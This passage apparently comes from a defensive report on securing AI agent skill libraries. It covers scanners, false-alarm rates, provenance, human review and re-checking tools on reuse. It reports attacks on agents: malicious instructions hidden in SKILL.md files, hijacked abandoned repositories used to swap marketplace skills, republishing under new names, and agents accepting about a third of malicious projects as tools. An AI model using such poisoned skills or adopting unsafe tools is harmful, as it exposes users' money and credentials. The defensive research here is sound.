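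Code scanning looks for known dangerous patterns without running the skill, so it can find code that a test never triggers. Scanning is particularly useful for skills with scripts. Moving exact rules into scripts makes a skill easier to test, but *SkillProbe* (2026) cites an audit of 31,132 skills in which those with scripts were about twice as likely to have a security weakness as those without.

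Many attacks are in a skill's instructions rather than its code. In the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues labelled, 84 percent of the weaknesses were in the SKILL.md file and 8.5 percent were in scripts. A model can check both, but it may need to be told to look for danger. When Shao and colleagues told agents to assess a project's safety before turning it into a tool, one model's refusal rate rose from 7.3 to 69 percent and another's from 2.7 to 68.5 percent. Both still accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects.

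Scanners also disagree with each other. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, compared scanners on skills from public marketplaces and found that the share flagged ranged from 3.8 to 41.9 percent, depending on the scanner. Of the 27,111 skills that five scanners had all checked, at least one scanner flagged 8,402, but all five flagged only 33.

Most of these flags are probably false alarms. If one skill in 630 is malicious, as in Liu and colleagues' sample, then even if a scanner that flags 3.8 percent of skills catches every malicious one, about 96 percent of its flags are wrong. A gate that rejected every flagged edit would block many good ones.

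Holzbauer and colleagues compared each flagged skill with the software project around it, and only 15 of 2,887 flagged cases still looked suspicious. Two reviewers checked 18 of the flagged projects by hand and judged them all harmless, but with so small a sample, up to about 15 percent of the flagged projects could still be malicious. An attacker could also put a harmful skill in a harmless-looking project. For an agent's own edits, the gate could compare each flagged action with the skill's stated purpose. For example, calling the payment tool fits the purpose of a refund skill, but reading saved passwords does not.

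Provenance checks show where a skill came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 marketplace skills that pointed to seven abandoned code repositories. An attacker could have registered the old owners' account names and replaced the skills without changing the marketplace listings. One of the skills had more than 2,000 downloads. A library can prevent this by storing its own copy of each skill and checking that later downloads match it.

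Blocking known attackers is less reliable. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* describes how they republish the same skill under new names. A trustworthy source doesn't guarantee safety either. The unsafe tools in Shao and colleagues' experiment came from the agents themselves, so their provenance was clear. For such edits, provenance is more useful after something goes wrong. If the library records which model wrote each edit and which outside material it used, its maintainers can find and undo every edit with the same source.

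Human reviewers can judge whether an unusual action has a good reason. In Liu and colleagues' study, two researchers separately examined 762 skills that had behaved suspiciously in test runs. They read the code and logs and compared each skill's behavior with its description. They agreed on 94.5 percent of the skills and confirmed 157 as malicious. Many of the others were legitimate security tools, which an automatic rule might have blocked.

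However, those reviewers saw less than 1 percent of the original 98,380 skills. Automated checks chose which ones, so the reviewers could not catch anything the checks missed. A shop has far fewer skills and could have a person review every edit that handles money, asks for a new permission or copies material from outside. The reviewer should see the instructions and the gate's record of network and file access as well as the test results.

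A review before saving can't prevent an agent from later using a safe tool in an unsafe way. Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool before it enters the library and having a model judge its safety again whenever an agent reuses it in a new context. They didn't test this, and the second check would add a model call to each such reuse. A team could make fewer of these calls by repeating the check only when a skill receives a new kind of data or gains access to a new tool.
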